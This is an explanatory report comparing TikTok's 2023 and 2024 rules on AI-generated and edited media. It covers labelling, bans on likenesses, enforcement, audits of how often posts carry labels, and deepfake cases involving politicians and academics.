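# TikTok's 2024 rules on edited media and AI-generated content

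## TikTok's rulebook and the 2023 rule on synthetic media

On 17 April 2024 TikTok released a new version of its Community Guidelines, the public rules on what users may post and what the app may recommend. The new version took effect on 17 May and replaced a year-old section called "Synthetic and Manipulated Media" with one called "Edited Media and AI-Generated Content (AIGC)". The new section, in TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2024), required users to label realistic images, video and sound that AI had generated or significantly edited. TikTok banned some material even if it was labelled: fakes made to look like reports from an authoritative source, fake crisis events, several kinds of false portrayal of public figures, realistic-looking people under 18, and the likeness of private adults without their permission.

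How much of the 2024 rules was new depends on the wording of the 2023 section on synthetic media. The effect of either text on users depends on how TikTok enforces its guidelines, so this section covers enforcement first.

### How the guidelines work

The guidelines cover every account and every post, including private posts. TikTok states each rule briefly, with definitions and examples underneath, and its *Community Guidelines* (2023) warn that the examples do not cover everything. TikTok removes posts that break a rule and may limit posts with mature themes to adults. It also keeps some posts out of the For You feed, its main recommended feed, because it considers them unsuitable for a broad audience. Viewers can still reach those posts by searching or by following the account.

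The For You restriction hardly mattered for synthetic media. TikTok's 2023 list of content barred from the feed included general conspiracy theories, unverified claims about emergencies and most QR codes, but not synthetic media. The 2024 section on AI-generated content has no such list. In both years, the penalty for a fake that broke the rule was removal, although TikTok could keep a post out of the feed while fact-checkers reviewed it.

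TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2024), filed with the state's attorney general two weeks before the new guidelines came out, describes how the company removes posts. Software first checks each upload's keywords, images, titles, descriptions and audio. It removes a post without human review only when it detects a violation with high confidence, mostly in clear-cut areas such as nudity and the safety of minors. Human moderators review doubtful posts, posts that users have reported and some that have become popular. Suspected misinformation goes to specialists with direct access to fact-checkers. Judging whether a clip of a politician is fake, and whether it misleads anyone, seems much more likely to fall to those specialists than to the software.

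A violation normally earns the account a strike. TikTok counts strikes by policy area or by feature (such as comments or direct messages), weighs them by severity and permanently bans an account that reaches the threshold. The 2023 guidelines listed repeated violations within 90 days as a ground for a ban, and *Accounts and Features* (2024) keeps that ground but drops the 90 days. One severe violation is also enough for a ban. Severe violations include threats of violence, child sexual abuse material and real-world torture. Deceptive deepfakes (realistic AI fakes of real people) are not on the list in either year, so a user who posted one would ordinarily lose the video and collect a strike. Sexual fakes of children are an exception, because TikTok (2024), in its rules on safety and civility, counts highly realistic AI-generated material as child sexual abuse material.

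TikTok applies different account penalties to governments, politicians and news organisations. It removes their offending posts, as it does anyone's, and bans their accounts for a single severe violation. For repeated lesser violations, it temporarily keeps their posts out of the For You feed and their followers' feeds, and in limited circumstances temporarily stops them from posting. A politician's account that repeatedly published deepfakes of an opponent would therefore face temporary restrictions, while an ordinary account would risk a permanent ban.

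When TikTok removes a post, it tells the user why. The user can appeal each decision once, according to the company's answers in *FAQs about TikTok Community Guidelines* (Aimuengheuwa, 2024). Appeals often succeed, at least for hate speech. In the last quarter of 2023, TikTok removed 579,892 videos in the United States for hate speech. Users appealed 108,098 times, and the company reversed itself in 63,673 cases, or about 59 per cent of the appeals.

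TikTok can also leave up a post that breaks a rule. TikTok's *Enforcement* (2024) lists six "public interest exceptions": documentary, educational, medical and scientific, counterspeech (content that answers or criticises harmful speech), satirical, and artistic. The 2023 guidelines had the same six. Whether an exception applies depends on context, and TikTok advises users to make the context clear with captions, a voice-over or stickers. It may attach conditions to a post it allows, such as a warning, a screen that viewers must click through or, in the 2024 text, exclusion from the For You feed. It grants no exception where a post may cause extreme harm, for example by showing a suicide. The exceptions are discretionary, as TikTok says only that it "may" allow such content, so a satirist whose deepfake of a prime minister is removed can cite the satirical exception on appeal but has no guarantee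 of success.

### The ban before 2023

TikTok first wrote an explicit rule against deepfakes in August 2020, during the US presidential campaign. In *Combating misinformation and election interference on TikTok*, Pappas (2020), then general manager of TikTok's US business, announced a ban on synthetic or manipulated content that distorts the truth of events in a way that could cause harm. Pappas added that the guidelines had already broadly covered such fakes and that the new wording only clarified the policy.

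By October 2022 the ban was a single line in a list of harmful misinformation. TikTok (2022) prohibited "Digital Forgeries (Synthetic Media or Manipulated Media)" that both misled users by distorting the truth of events and caused significant harm to the person shown, other people or society. Users did not have to label synthetic or manipulated media. The line did not distinguish between public figures, private individuals and children, although separate rules on sexual content and on the abuse of minors did cover digitally altered images.

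### What the 2023 rule required

TikTok introduced the section on synthetic media in a general rewrite of its guidelines, published on 21 March 2023 and in force from 21 April. The company was under political pressure at the time. In *TikTok updates content rulebook as pressure from West builds*, Udayavani (2023) reports that a growing number of governments had banned the app from official devices, partly over fears that it could spread misinformation, and that its chief executive was due before the US Congress the week the rewrite was published. In *Helping creators understand our rules with refreshed Community Guidelines*, De Bailliencourt (2023) listed the rules on synthetic media first among the key changes.

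TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) contains the full text. It defines synthetic media as content that AI technology has created or modified, and realistic scenes as those with fake people, places or events that look real. Users had to disclose synthetic or manipulated media that showed realistic scenes. A sticker or a caption would do, with a word such as "synthetic", "fake", "not real" or "altered". (TikTok added a dedicated labelling tool only in September 2023.)

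TikTok worded the rule loosely on one point. Its summary required users to disclose "synthetic or manipulated media", but its list of prohibited content covered only *synthetic* media without a label. Someone who faked a street scene by hand in ordinary editing software had to disclose it according to the summary, but the list gave TikTok no stated ground for removing it unless the scene also misled people about real events.

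Next came the bans on likenesses, which applied whether or not the user had added a label. They covered sound as well as pictures, so a cloned voice counted. TikTok prohibited synthetic media with the likeness of:

- a real young person;
- a real adult who was a private figure;
- an adult public figure, if the content served as a political or commercial endorsement or violated any other TikTok policy.

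The section made no exceptions to the first two bans, even for people who consented. Read literally, the rule stopped an office worker from posting an AI portrait of themselves, though TikTok probably did not mean to go that far.

TikTok allowed "more latitude" for synthetic media of public figures, but said it did not want these figures abused or people misled about political or financial issues. It banned using such media for political or commercial endorsements, or in ways that broke its other policies, including those on hate speech, sexual exploitation and serious harassment. The endorsement ban is the part of the rule that later accounts most often misdate. From April 2023, it covered both a fake film star selling an investment scheme and a fake governor backing a candidate. Udayavani reported the ban on the day TikTok published it.

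The last prohibition covered material that someone had edited, spliced or combined, with or without AI, "in a way that may mislead a person about real-world events". Laying new audio over old video was one example. The same line appeared in the misinformation section, which was limited to falsehoods that may cause significant harm. The synthetic media section had no such limit, so the ban there was broader, as written, than the 2022 ban on digital forgeries.

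TikTok allowed synthetic media of public figures "in certain contexts, including artistic and educational content". Its two examples were a celebrity doing a popular TikTok dance and a historical figure in a history lesson.

The 2023 section does not settle whether some labeled deepfakes of public figures are allowed. Suppose a user posted a deepfake of a president announcing a troop withdrawal, with a small caption marking it as altered. The video shows no endorsement and does not harass the president. The splicing clause would probably cover it if viewers could still take it for real, but the user could argue that the caption prevented that.

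TikTok was nonetheless ahead of most of its competitors. *Platforms’ Policies on AI-Manipulated and Generated Misinformation* (Miguel, 2023), written for the research group EU DisinfoLab, compared TikTok with Facebook, Instagram, YouTube and X, and found that only Facebook and TikTok directly mentioned artificial intelligence in their policies against disinformation. In November 2023, YouTube announced that it would require users to disclose realistic synthetic content, starting in the following months. Meta's disclosure rule, announced the same month, covered only advertisements about politics, elections and social issues. TikTok's rule had applied to all users since April.

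### Public figures and private figures

Much of the scheme depends on who counts as a public figure. In both 2023 and 2024, TikTok defines a public figure as someone aged 18 or over with a "significant" public role. Its examples are politicians, celebrities, business leaders and government officials.

The 2023 section used "private figure" without defining it. In 2024, TikTok defined it as everyone under 18 and every adult who is not a public figure. This only spells out what the earlier text implied, so a 17-year-old pop star with millions of followers is a private figure under both versions.

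TikTok explains the distinction in its 2024 rules on harassment. It says that public figures receive public attention and have ways to counter negative speech, and that some content about them may be in the public interest. These reasons fit a head of government well, but fit a village councillor or a moderately popular creator less well. TikTok sets no follower count or other test for "significant", so moderators have to decide such cases one at a time.

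### The release of the 2024 version

TikTok published the new guidelines a month before they took effect and announced them region by region. The Turkish announcement came out on 18 April (TikTok, 2024) and the South African one on 22 April (TikTok, 2024). In the South African post, the company said it had added and updated definitions to clarify its policies, such as those of hate speech and health misinformation. It also promised more detail on how it moderates search, live video and the For You feed. It did not mention AI, although it had just rewritten the section on synthetic media, which had led its announcement a year before.

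US press coverage had a similar emphasis. Engadget's *TikTok is trying to clean up its ‘For You’ recommendations* led with penalties for creators who repeatedly post "problematic" content, and Gizmodo's *TikTok is going to war with grifting gym bros* led with health misinformation and body image. TikTok publicised the 2023 rule but said little about its replacement, which may be part of the reason the AI section's history is easy to get wrong.

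The post introduced two changes to enforcement. One was a warning strike for a first violation. Another US report, *TikTok to start banning problematic content from its For You feed*, traces this change to a blog post by Adam Presser, TikTok's head of operations and trust and safety. TikTok still removes the video, but the warning does not count towards a ban. Each account gets one warning, for a less severe violation, and Aimuengheuwa adds that a user who successfully appeals it becomes eligible for another. Someone with no earlier violations who forgot to label a realistic AI video would therefore lose only the video.

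The other change lets TikTok temporarily make everything on an account ineligible for the For You feed, and harder to find in search, if the creator repeatedly posts content that falls short of the feed's standards. TikTok notifies the creator, who can appeal, but it keeps the threshold secret so that people cannot game it. The 2023 guidelines had already warned that such accounts might become harder to find in search, so only the loss of the feed was new. The press gave this measure most of its attention, but it has little bearing on AI-generated content, because TikTok removes fakes that violate the AI section and counts them towards the account's strikes.

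## Labels, minors and private individuals in the 2024 text

### Which posts needed a label

From May 2024, users had to label anything that AI had "completely generated or significantly edited" if it contained realistic-appearing scenes or people. TikTok counted an edit as significant if it showed people doing or saying something they had not done or said, or if it changed their appearance so much that they were hard to recognise. Its examples were certain face filters and an animation of a person. A scene or person was "realistic-appearing" if it would lead someone to believe the person was real or the event had happened, for instance because it looked like a photograph. AI-generated paintings, cartoons and anime therefore needed no label, although TikTok's definition of AI-generated content included them.

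TikTok exempted edits that left the core meaning of the content unchanged, such as minor retouching, changing background objects, and using TikTok's own effects or filters. The exemption for effects and filters is hard to reconcile with the definition of a significant edit, which includes "certain face filters". In a help page that still refers to the 2023 policy, TikTok explains that a video made only with TikTok effects needs no label because the name of the effect already gives viewers the context. Someone who also alters the video with other AI tools still has to follow the labelling rules. Labelling unaltered footage as AI-generated also breaks the rules, and TikTok may remove the post.

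The definition of a significant edit mentions only people. Suppose a user films an empty street and uses an AI tool to add a flood. The result looks real and its meaning has changed, so the exemption does not apply, but nobody in the video does or says anything, so the definition does not cover the edit. Moderators would presumably still want a label, or would remove the video as a fake crisis event.

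The word "significantly" narrowed the 2023 duty, which covered realistic scenes that AI had "created or modified" to any degree. Before TikTok added the phrase to its guidelines, *New labels for disclosing AI-generated content* (2023) described the company's new label as suitable for anything "completely generated or significantly edited by AI".

The 2024 rules kept the 2023 mismatch over fakes made without AI. In the summary paragraph, TikTok required a label on realistic-looking "AIGC or edited media", but in the detailed list it required one only if AI had generated or edited the content.

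Partnership on AI's *How TikTok launched new AI labeling policies to prevent misleading content* lists deciding where to draw the line for disclosure among the challenges TikTok faced. TikTok had supported the non-profit's voluntary framework for synthetic media since the framework launched in February 2023, and supporters had to submit case studies on how they applied it. The framework offered little help in setting the threshold. Partnership on AI's *From Principles to Practices* (2024), a review of 11 case studies published five weeks before TikTok released its new guidelines, lists clearer thresholds for what is "synthetic enough" to disclose among the matters for future versions. The review also recommends labelling creative uses of synthetic media, though in a different way, because they can cause harm unintentionally. TikTok did not go that far, since it did not require labels on AI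 cartoons.

### The creator label and Content Credentials

In September 2023, TikTok added a switch that creators could turn on when posting to put a standard label on the video. The company consulted David Rand, an MIT researcher who studies how viewers perceive such labels and had found that people around the world widely understand the term "AI generated". The 2024 rule accepted either this label or the user's own clear caption, watermark or sticker.

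In the same announcement, TikTok said it would test a label it could apply automatically, and that it was putting "AI" in the names of its AI effects. Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok says it’s working on automatic AI content detection* reports that critics complained earlier that year about a beauty filter because TikTok did not at first disclose that the filter used AI.

On 9 May 2024, eight days before the new guidelines took effect, TikTok began automatically labelling AI-generated material from outside the platform. The labelling relies on Content Credentials, a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. An AI tool that follows the standard attaches metadata to each image or video it produces, recording how the file was made. When a user uploads the file, TikTok's software reads the metadata and adds an "AI-generated" label,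 even if the user discloses nothing. Chapman (2024) reports in *TikTok commits to labeling AI-generated content to combat misinformation* that TikTok started with images and video and promised to add audio soon. It also planned to attach credentials to content made on TikTok, so that other platforms could recognise it after a download.

The method works only if the companies that build AI tools have them attach metadata that TikTok can read. TikTok acknowledged this dependence in its case study, quoted by Partnership on AI, saying that more metadata or watermarking from those companies "would greatly benefit our detection and labeling efforts". TikTok's *Supporting responsible, transparent AI-generated content* lists detection software, alerts from experts and fact-checkers, keyword searches and user reports as other ways the company finds AI content. Gutelle (2026) reports that TikTok has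 since joined the C2PA's steering committee.

### Minors and private adults

A label did not exempt a video from the rules on likeness. TikTok tightened one of the two rules that protected people outside public life and loosened the other.

The 2023 ban covered synthetic media with the likeness of a real young person. The 2024 list prohibited "realistic-appearing people under the age of 18", which included children who did not exist. A user who posted AI videos of a photorealistic girl could no longer argue that she was not real. Moderators also no longer had to work out whether an image depicted a real child, but they did have to judge the age of invented people, and TikTok gave no test for that.

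The summary paragraph was narrower. In it, TikTok (2024) prohibited "the likeness of young people" and defined a likeness as a clear representation of an individual. An invented child hardly fits that definition, so someone who read only the summary could think that the 2023 rule still stood. TikTok's page on responsible AI content repeats the summary's version. The company's March 2026 report to the EU, written when newer guidelines applied, also gives two versions of the rule on minors, one limited to risks of sexualisation, bullying or privacy.

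For private adults, TikTok replaced the flat ban of 2023 with a ban on using their likeness "if we become aware it was used without their permission". This allowed likenesses used with consent and brought TikTok closer to the Partnership on AI's recommendation to seek consent when synthetic media directly involves a real person's likeness. But the condition about awareness put much of the burden on the person shown. TikTok did not ask users for proof of permission, and a moderator cannot tell from a video whether the person in it agreed to appear. That person would normally have to find or hear about the video and report it. The summary prohibited using a private adult's likeness without permission and did not include the condition about awareness. A user who posted a deepfake of a colleague without permission therefore broke the rule in the summary immediately, but broke the rule in the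 list only when TikTok found out.

The definition of likeness could matter as much as consent. TikTok's definition included a person's face, body, distinctive appearance, gestures and mannerisms. Al-Akhras, in *AI videos of sexualised black women removed from TikTok after BBC investigation*, reports that Riya Ulan found someone had turned a video of her into one of an AI-generated woman with exceptionally dark skin, with the same pose, clothes and backdrop. Ulan could argue that the body and gestures were still hers, while the uploader could answer that nobody would recognise her. TikTok removed videos of this kind after the BBC's investigation.

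Under a separate provision, TikTok allowed the likeness of a deceased person in certain educational settings, such as a First World War veteran in a museum exhibit. It did not mention permission from relatives.

### Four videos under both rules

Examples show the combined effect of these changes. Suppose an adult who is not a public figure posts four videos, none of them sexual, abusive or misleading about real events.

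| Video | 2023 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| An invented child who looks real | Could stay up with a label | Subject to removal, even with a label |
| An invented cartoon child | Could stay up without a label | Could stay up without a label |
| A neighbour who agreed to appear in a realistic AI video | Subject to removal | Could stay up with a label |
| The user's own selfie, lightly retouched with AI | Subject to removal, if read literally | Could stay up without a label |

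The 2023 rules prohibited the selfie because they banned all likenesses of private adults, including a user's own. The consent rule and the retouching exemption lifted that prohibition in 2024. If AI changed the face so much that friends could no longer recognise it, the edit would count as significant and the video would need a label.

The cartoon is a simple case only if the child is invented. The 2023 ban did not require a realistic style, so it would have covered a cartoon of the neighbour's real son. In 2024, the same cartoon would have broken the rule in the summary, because it is a likeness of a young person, but not the rule in the list, because the boy would not appear realistic.

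### How often AI posts carried a label

Researchers at AI Forensics, a European non-profit, tested compliance with the labelling duty twice while the 2024 rule was in force. For *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025) searched TikTok for 13 hashtags on politics, history, health and the pope, using accounts in Spain, Germany and Poland. They ran the searches on 16 and 26 June 2025 and examined the top 30 results for each. Two people independently judged whether each video contained AI imagery, without seeing its labels or hashtags, and discussed their disagreements (about 4 per cent of cases after an initial training round).

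About a quarter of the results contained AI imagery. Of those videos, 58 per cent in the first collection and 41 per cent in the second had no label or other disclosure. TikTok had added one of the labels, and creators had added the rest. Creators labelled 53 per cent of the videos that consisted entirely of AI imagery, but only 17 per cent of those that mixed it with other footage. People who use a few AI clips in a longer video may not think of the whole video as AI content, or may hope that nobody notices.

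Stanusch and colleagues also found that some disclosures were hard to see. TikTok accepted a hashtag or a remark in the description as disclosure, but the app cuts off long descriptions, so a viewer might have to tap to find "#ai" at the end of a list. Such a disclosure seems to fall short of the "clear" caption the guidelines require.

The second test followed accounts that posted AI content almost exclusively. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Accounts*, trained a new TikTok account to show an interest in AI videos, collected the accounts that its For You feed recommended, and monitored 354 of them from 13 August to 13 September 2025. The 2024 rule applied until the last day. The breakdown of labels covers about 25,000 posts:

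- 55 per cent had no label or disclosure;
- 30 per cent had the creator label;
- 12 per cent had a disclosure in the description;
- 1.4 per cent had a label from TikTok.

In the remaining 1.2 per cent, or 293 posts, a hidden marker in the data appeared to show that TikTok's system had checked the post and wrongly classified it as not AI-generated. Only a tenth of the creators labelled everything, and almost 30 per cent labelled nothing.

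The researchers counted all AI imagery, including cartoons and animated animals that needed no label, so neither figure for unlabelled posts is a rate of rule-breaking. This makes little difference in the June test, because more than 80 per cent of the AI videos were photorealistic. It could matter more for the 354 accounts, several of which drew their largest audiences with animated or plainly absurd clips. The sample also came from a feed that the researchers had deliberately filled with AI content, so it does not represent TikTok as a whole. These limitations do not easily explain the low share of labels from TikTok, since the company had been reading Content Credentials for over a year.

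The online publication Indicator tested automatic labelling more directly in October 2025, after TikTok had replaced the 2024 rule. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no other AI videos. It declined to comment on the record. TikTok, Meta and Pinterest did not dispute the findings and described AI labelling as a work in progress.

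Labelling had improved somewhat by March 2026, when Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. TikTok labelled about one third of the posts it received, compared with 67 per cent for LinkedIn and Pinterest and roughly half for YouTube. Whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device used to upload it and the platform. Meta's tool, for example, did not appear to attach Content Credentials. It marked its images with a different metadata field. According to IPTC, the standards body behind that field, Instagram recognised some of these images, but TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube did not.

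### Tests of the rule on minors

In the AI Forensics study of 354 accounts, Stanusch and colleagues also found accounts that specialised in sexualised AI figures with childlike features. Three of the ten accounts that posted most during the month fell into their "young girls" category, and one of these uploaded 136 videos that averaged about 33,000 views each. The researchers warn that their method steered the feed towards videos of women's bodies, so the proportion means little. But the 2024 list banned any realistic-appearing person under 18, sexualised or not, and these accounts were posting such figures several times a day.

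In December 2025, the Spanish fact-checking organisation Maldita.es tested what happened when someone reported AI videos of sexualised minors. TikTok's newer guidelines, in force by then, expressly prohibited accounts focused on AI images of young people in sexualised poses or in clothing suited to adults. Desmarais (2025), in *Thousands of AI videos featuring sexualised minors shared on TikTok, report finds*, reports more than 20 accounts with over 5,200 videos in total of young girls in bikinis, school uniforms and tight clothing. Most of the videos Maldita.es analysed had no mark identifying them as AI. Some had the watermark of AI Alive, TikTok's own tool for animating still pictures.

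On 2 December, Maldita.es used the app's reporting tools to flag 15 of the accounts and 60 videos as sexually suggestive behaviour by youth. Duffy's *Videos of sexually suggestive, AI-generated children are racking up millions of likes* reports that within three days TikTok had decided that 14 accounts broke no rule and had restricted the other. It cleared 46 of the videos and removed or restricted 14. Maldita.es's appeals over the accounts all failed, each exactly 30 minutes after filing, which suggests that no person looked at them closely. Its appeals over the videos led TikTok to remove three more and restrict one, so 42 of the 60 stayed up. A week later, at least one account and one video that TikTok had cleared were gone, and Maldita.es could not establish why.

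TikTok did not comment to Duffy on the report itself, but pointed to its zero-tolerance policy and said that it proactively removes 97 per cent of content that violates its AI rules. That figure does not rebut the complaint, because TikTok had judged most of the reported videos to be within the rules, and a video it wrongly cleared would not count as a violation in its statistics.

The news site Malaysiakini (2026) spent two months investigating the same ban in Malaysia. According to Marketing-Interactive, Malaysiakini reported 22 accounts through TikTok's complaints system and then referred them to the national communications regulator, alleging that TikTok's automated moderation had not dealt with them adequately.

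## Public figures, fake news sources and crisis events in the 2024 text

In 2024, a label was enough for most realistic AI content. Apart from the rules on children and private adults, the main exception was for fakes about news and public life. Even with a label, TikTok prohibited "misleading AIGC or edited media" that falsely showed:

- content that seemed to come from a respected news outlet or another authoritative source;
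- a natural disaster, an armed conflict or another crisis;
- a public figure whom others degrade or harass, or who commits crimes or antisocial acts;
- a public figure taking a position on a political issue, a commercial product or a matter of public importance, such as an election;
- a public figure being politically endorsed or condemned by an individual or group.

The TikTok archive copy of the 2024 page has the summary and the definitions but lacks this list. The list appears twice in TikTok's *Report March 2025* (2025), filed under the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation and covering the second half of 2024. The summary's only examples for public figures are being bullied, making an endorsement and being endorsed. It omits cases such as a fake senator discussing a war, which the rules also covered.

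### What was new

The ban on fake endorsements dated from 2023, when TikTok already stated on a help page that a label did not make them acceptable. The 2024 ban on "taking a position" was broader. A fake video of a governor backing a candidate broke both rules. The 2023 ban did not clearly cover a fake video of a governor calling for lower fuel taxes, since it endorsed nobody, but the 2024 ban did.

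TikTok also extended its ban to fakes that show a public figure being endorsed or attacked. In 2023 it had banned synthetic media of public figures "used for endorsements", which most naturally refers to a figure giving an endorsement. TikTok already prohibited serious harassment, but "degraded" in the 2024 text seems to cover less serious treatment too. The 2023 section had no equivalent to the 2024 rule on criminal and antisocial behaviour.

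The 2024 text named fake news reports and fake disasters as categories for the first time. Earlier rules had partly covered them. TikTok's misinformation rules in both 2023 and 2024 prohibited falsehoods that might cause panic about an emergency, and the 2023 ban on misleading edits and splices covered a fake bulletin cut together from real footage. An entirely AI-generated bulletin with a clear label was harder to prohibit under either rule.

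The 2024 list applied equally to AI content and edits made without AI. In 2023, the bans on depicting public figures covered only synthetic media, and edits made by hand fell under the splicing clause.

The 2024 rewrite loosened the rules in one respect by dropping that 2023 clause, which had banned any edited material that might mislead people about real-world events, whatever it showed. In 2024, the material also had to show something on the list. *Platforms fail to label and remove AI-generated and manipulated election content* (Frances-Wright and Meyer, 2024) describes an AI-generated picture of a crowd at a Kamala Harris rally. A parody account first posted it on X, and it spread with a false claim that her campaign had shared it. A similar picture made by editing a real photograph would have broken the 2023 clause, but it would show no news source, no crisis and no listed behaviour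 by a public figure, unless the crowd counts as a group endorsing Harris. TikTok could still have kept it out of the For You feed as election misinformation.

TikTok described the change inconsistently. In its EU report, it wrote that the policy "outlines our existing prohibitions" on fake sources, fake crises and false portrayals of public figures. Greer (2025), announcing that report in *TikTok’s Fifth Transparency Report*, wrote that the company had "tightened our policies prohibiting harmfully misleading AIGC". "Existing" may only mean that the prohibitions were in force by March 2025. The 2023 text already covered endorsements and serious harassment, but not statements of position or political condemnation. "Tightened" describes those additions better, but does not reflect the removal of the splicing clause. Greer also dates the tightening to the second half of 2024, after the new text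 took effect, so she may have meant changes to enforcement that TikTok did not publish.

### The definition of "misleading"

Every item on the 2024 list required the content to be misleading, which the 2023 ban on fake endorsements did not. TikTok defined misleading media as audio or visual content edited, for example by combining clips, to change its "composition, sequencing, or timing" in a way that alters its meaning and could mislead viewers about real-world events.

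A fake that spread in July 2024 fits this definition closely. After President Biden left the presidential race, TikTok users shared a recording in which Harris seemed to ramble about today, yesterday and tomorrow. In *Fake Harris audio spreads like wildfire on TikTok after Biden’s announcement*, Little (2024) counted more than 2,300 posts that used the sound, one of which had over 4.1 million views. Full Fact, in *Viral video of Kamala Harris uses impressionist’s audio*, traces the voice to a woman doing an impression. Someone had laid her audio over footage of a real speech from April 2023, possibly using AI to match the lips. Because the 2024 rule covered edited media, moderators did not need to establish whether AI was used.

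TikTok removed the audio on 22 July, the day Little's article appeared, and said it was "actively and aggressively removing this content", without saying which rule the posts broke. The ban on degrading a public figure seems the closest match, because the fake Harris takes no position on anything. Two months later, Frances-Wright and Meyer listed copies of the same video on X, Instagram and YouTube but none on TikTok.

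The definition fits a wholly generated video badly. If a user generates a news bulletin from a prompt about an earthquake that never happened, there is no original whose sequence, timing or meaning could have been changed. Read literally, the definition would cover a re-cut version of a real bulletin but not this invented one. TikTok is very unlikely to have intended this, since the term it was defining was "misleading AIGC or edited media". TikTok's page on responsible AI content uses a wider sense, prohibiting AI content that "could mislead viewers about the truth of real world events" and giving misleading edits as only one example. The wording was probably carried over from the 2023 splicing clause, which TikTok wrote for cut and combined material.

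TikTok warned that labelled content "may still be harmful", which implies that labelling a video would not protect it from removal. But a viewer who sees "AI-generated" across a fake speech is less likely to think it is real, so someone appealing a removal could argue that the video misled nobody. TikTok did not address this argument. Its strength would depend largely on how visible the label was and whether it remained when other people copied the video.

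### Five videos under both rules

The table assumes that each video looks realistic, has a clear label and is an ordinary post.

| Video | 2023 rule | 2024 rule |
|---|---|---|
| An AI version of a celebrity advertises a face cream without permission | Subject to removal | Subject to removal if misleading |
| The same advert, with the celebrity's consent | Subject to removal, if read literally | Could probably stay up |
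| An AI senator gives a view on a war | Could stay up unless it misled people about real events | Subject to removal if misleading |
| A fake union condemns a candidate | Could stay up unless it misled people about real events | Subject to removal if misleading |
| A spoof of a politician | Could probably stay up | Could stay up if plainly a spoof |

Neither the 2023 text nor the 2024 text had an exception for a celebrity who agreed to appear, but the 2024 text covered only media that "falsely shows" a public figure taking a position on a product. If the celebrity does endorse the product, the advert's central claim is true, so the rule would probably not apply. Similarly, TikTok's separate policy for paid advertising, *Misleading and false content* (2025), allows significantly edited or AI-generated advertisements that carry a label, but prohibits misuse of a public figure's likeness "without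 their permission" and lists "a false endorsement" as an example.

A user might have an AI double of the senator read out a statement that the senator published in writing. The video would report the senator's real position, but in a speech that never took place. TikTok did not say whether "falsely" referred to the position or to the speech.

The union video is difficult for a different reason. TikTok banned media that falsely showed a public figure "being politically endorsed or condemned", but the candidate may never appear on screen. A moderator would probably still apply the ban, since the harm comes from the invented condemnation. Under the 2023 rules, the same video might have counted as showing only invented union officials and no public figure's likeness.

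### Spoofs

In 2024, TikTok expressly allowed a public figure's likeness in "certain artistic or humorous settings", such as "a spoof about a politician". The 2023 allowance had covered "artistic and educational content" without mentioning humour. Educational uses now appeared only in the provision on dead people, so a teacher who wanted an AI video of a living former president had to rely on the general exception for educational content.

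Many political spoofs degrade their target or give the target absurd opinions, and both were on the list of banned depictions. Whether a spoof was allowed therefore depended mainly on whether it could mislead viewers, which is hard to judge when a joke looks real.

On 30 July 2025, Senator Amy Klobuchar helped lead a Senate hearing on data privacy. Someone turned the footage into a deepfake in which she made vulgar remarks about a jeans advert starring the actress Sydney Sweeney and complained that Democrats were "too fat to wear jeans or too ugly to go outside". Klobuchar writes in *What I Didn’t Say About Sydney Sweeney* that TikTok took the video down, Meta labelled it as AI and X refused to do either. She does not say why TikTok removed it.

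Techdirt (2025) treated the video as satire and criticised Klobuchar for wanting legal limits on such material. The absurd script supports that reading, and TikTok's humour allowance could have covered the video. But Klobuchar writes that the clip "looked and sounded very real" and that some viewers believed it. Lead Stories' *Video of Amy Klobuchar Saying "Perfect Titties" About the Sydney Sweeney Ad* (2025) describes a YouTube copy whose caption began "BREAKING!!!", as a news post might. Removing a copy like that was defensible under the 2024 text, though removing one with a prominent parody label would have been much harder to defend.

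Users who ran parody accounts also had to declare the parody in the display name, not only in the @username. Otherwise, TikTok could treat the account as impersonation and ban it.

### The Munich accord and election fakes

TikTok rewrote its rules in a year when more than 40 countries were due to hold elections. On 16 February 2024, two months before it released the new text, TikTok and other technology companies signed a voluntary agreement on election deepfakes at the Munich Security Conference. PBS's *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (2024) lists Adobe, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among the other signatories. Twelve more companies, including X, also signed.

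Munich Security Conference's *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (2024) covers two kinds of convincing AI-generated audio, video and images: those that deceptively fake or alter the appearance, voice or actions of candidates, election officials and other key participants, and those that give voters false information about when, where and how to vote. For 2024, the companies that signed it promised to seek to detect such content on their platforms and to respond "appropriately", for example by publishing policies or telling viewers that the content was made with AI, but they did not promise to remove any of it. They also undertook to pay attention to satire and other political expression.

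The accord may have influenced the new rule, although TikTok did not link the two when it announced the guidelines. The accord's definition covers any deceptive fake of a candidate's words or actions, and TikTok's 2024 list came closer to that than its 2023 ban on endorsements had. TikTok's rule was broader in other ways, because it also applied outside elections, to product claims and to edits made without AI. The accord only acknowledged that such "cheapfakes" could do similar harm.

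In September 2024, Frances-Wright and Meyer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, tested whether the signatories were keeping their commitments. They searched Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, X and TikTok for 12 widely debunked fakes and easily found 154 posts that the platforms had neither removed nor properly labelled. The posts had 51 million recorded views, not counting those on Facebook and Instagram. The researchers questioned the accord's usefulness because of these failures. They do not give a total for TikTok alone, so readers cannot use the study to rank it against the other platforms.

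After Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna were cancelled because of a terrorist threat, users posted AI images on TikTok and X of the singer in a Trump campaign hat and of fans in "Swifties for Trump" shirts. The images had 17.2 million views across the two platforms. TikTok had banned false endorsements by public figures since April 2023, so the image of Swift stayed up because of a failure of enforcement. The fan images better illustrate the 2024 change, which extended the ban to false endorsements of a public figure by a group.

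### Deepfaked health experts

A case from August 2025 tested the rules on people with some public standing but little fame. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* (2025) begins with David Taylor-Robinson, a children's public health doctor at the University of Liverpool, who learned from a colleague on 11 August that he was on TikTok. An account called @better_healthy_life had altered footage of a conference talk so that he seemed to discuss a supposed menopause symptom called "thermometer leg" and recommend a probiotic. Other videos used footage of him before a parliamentary committee. The account also posted eight fakes of Duncan Selbie, a former chief executive of Public Health England.

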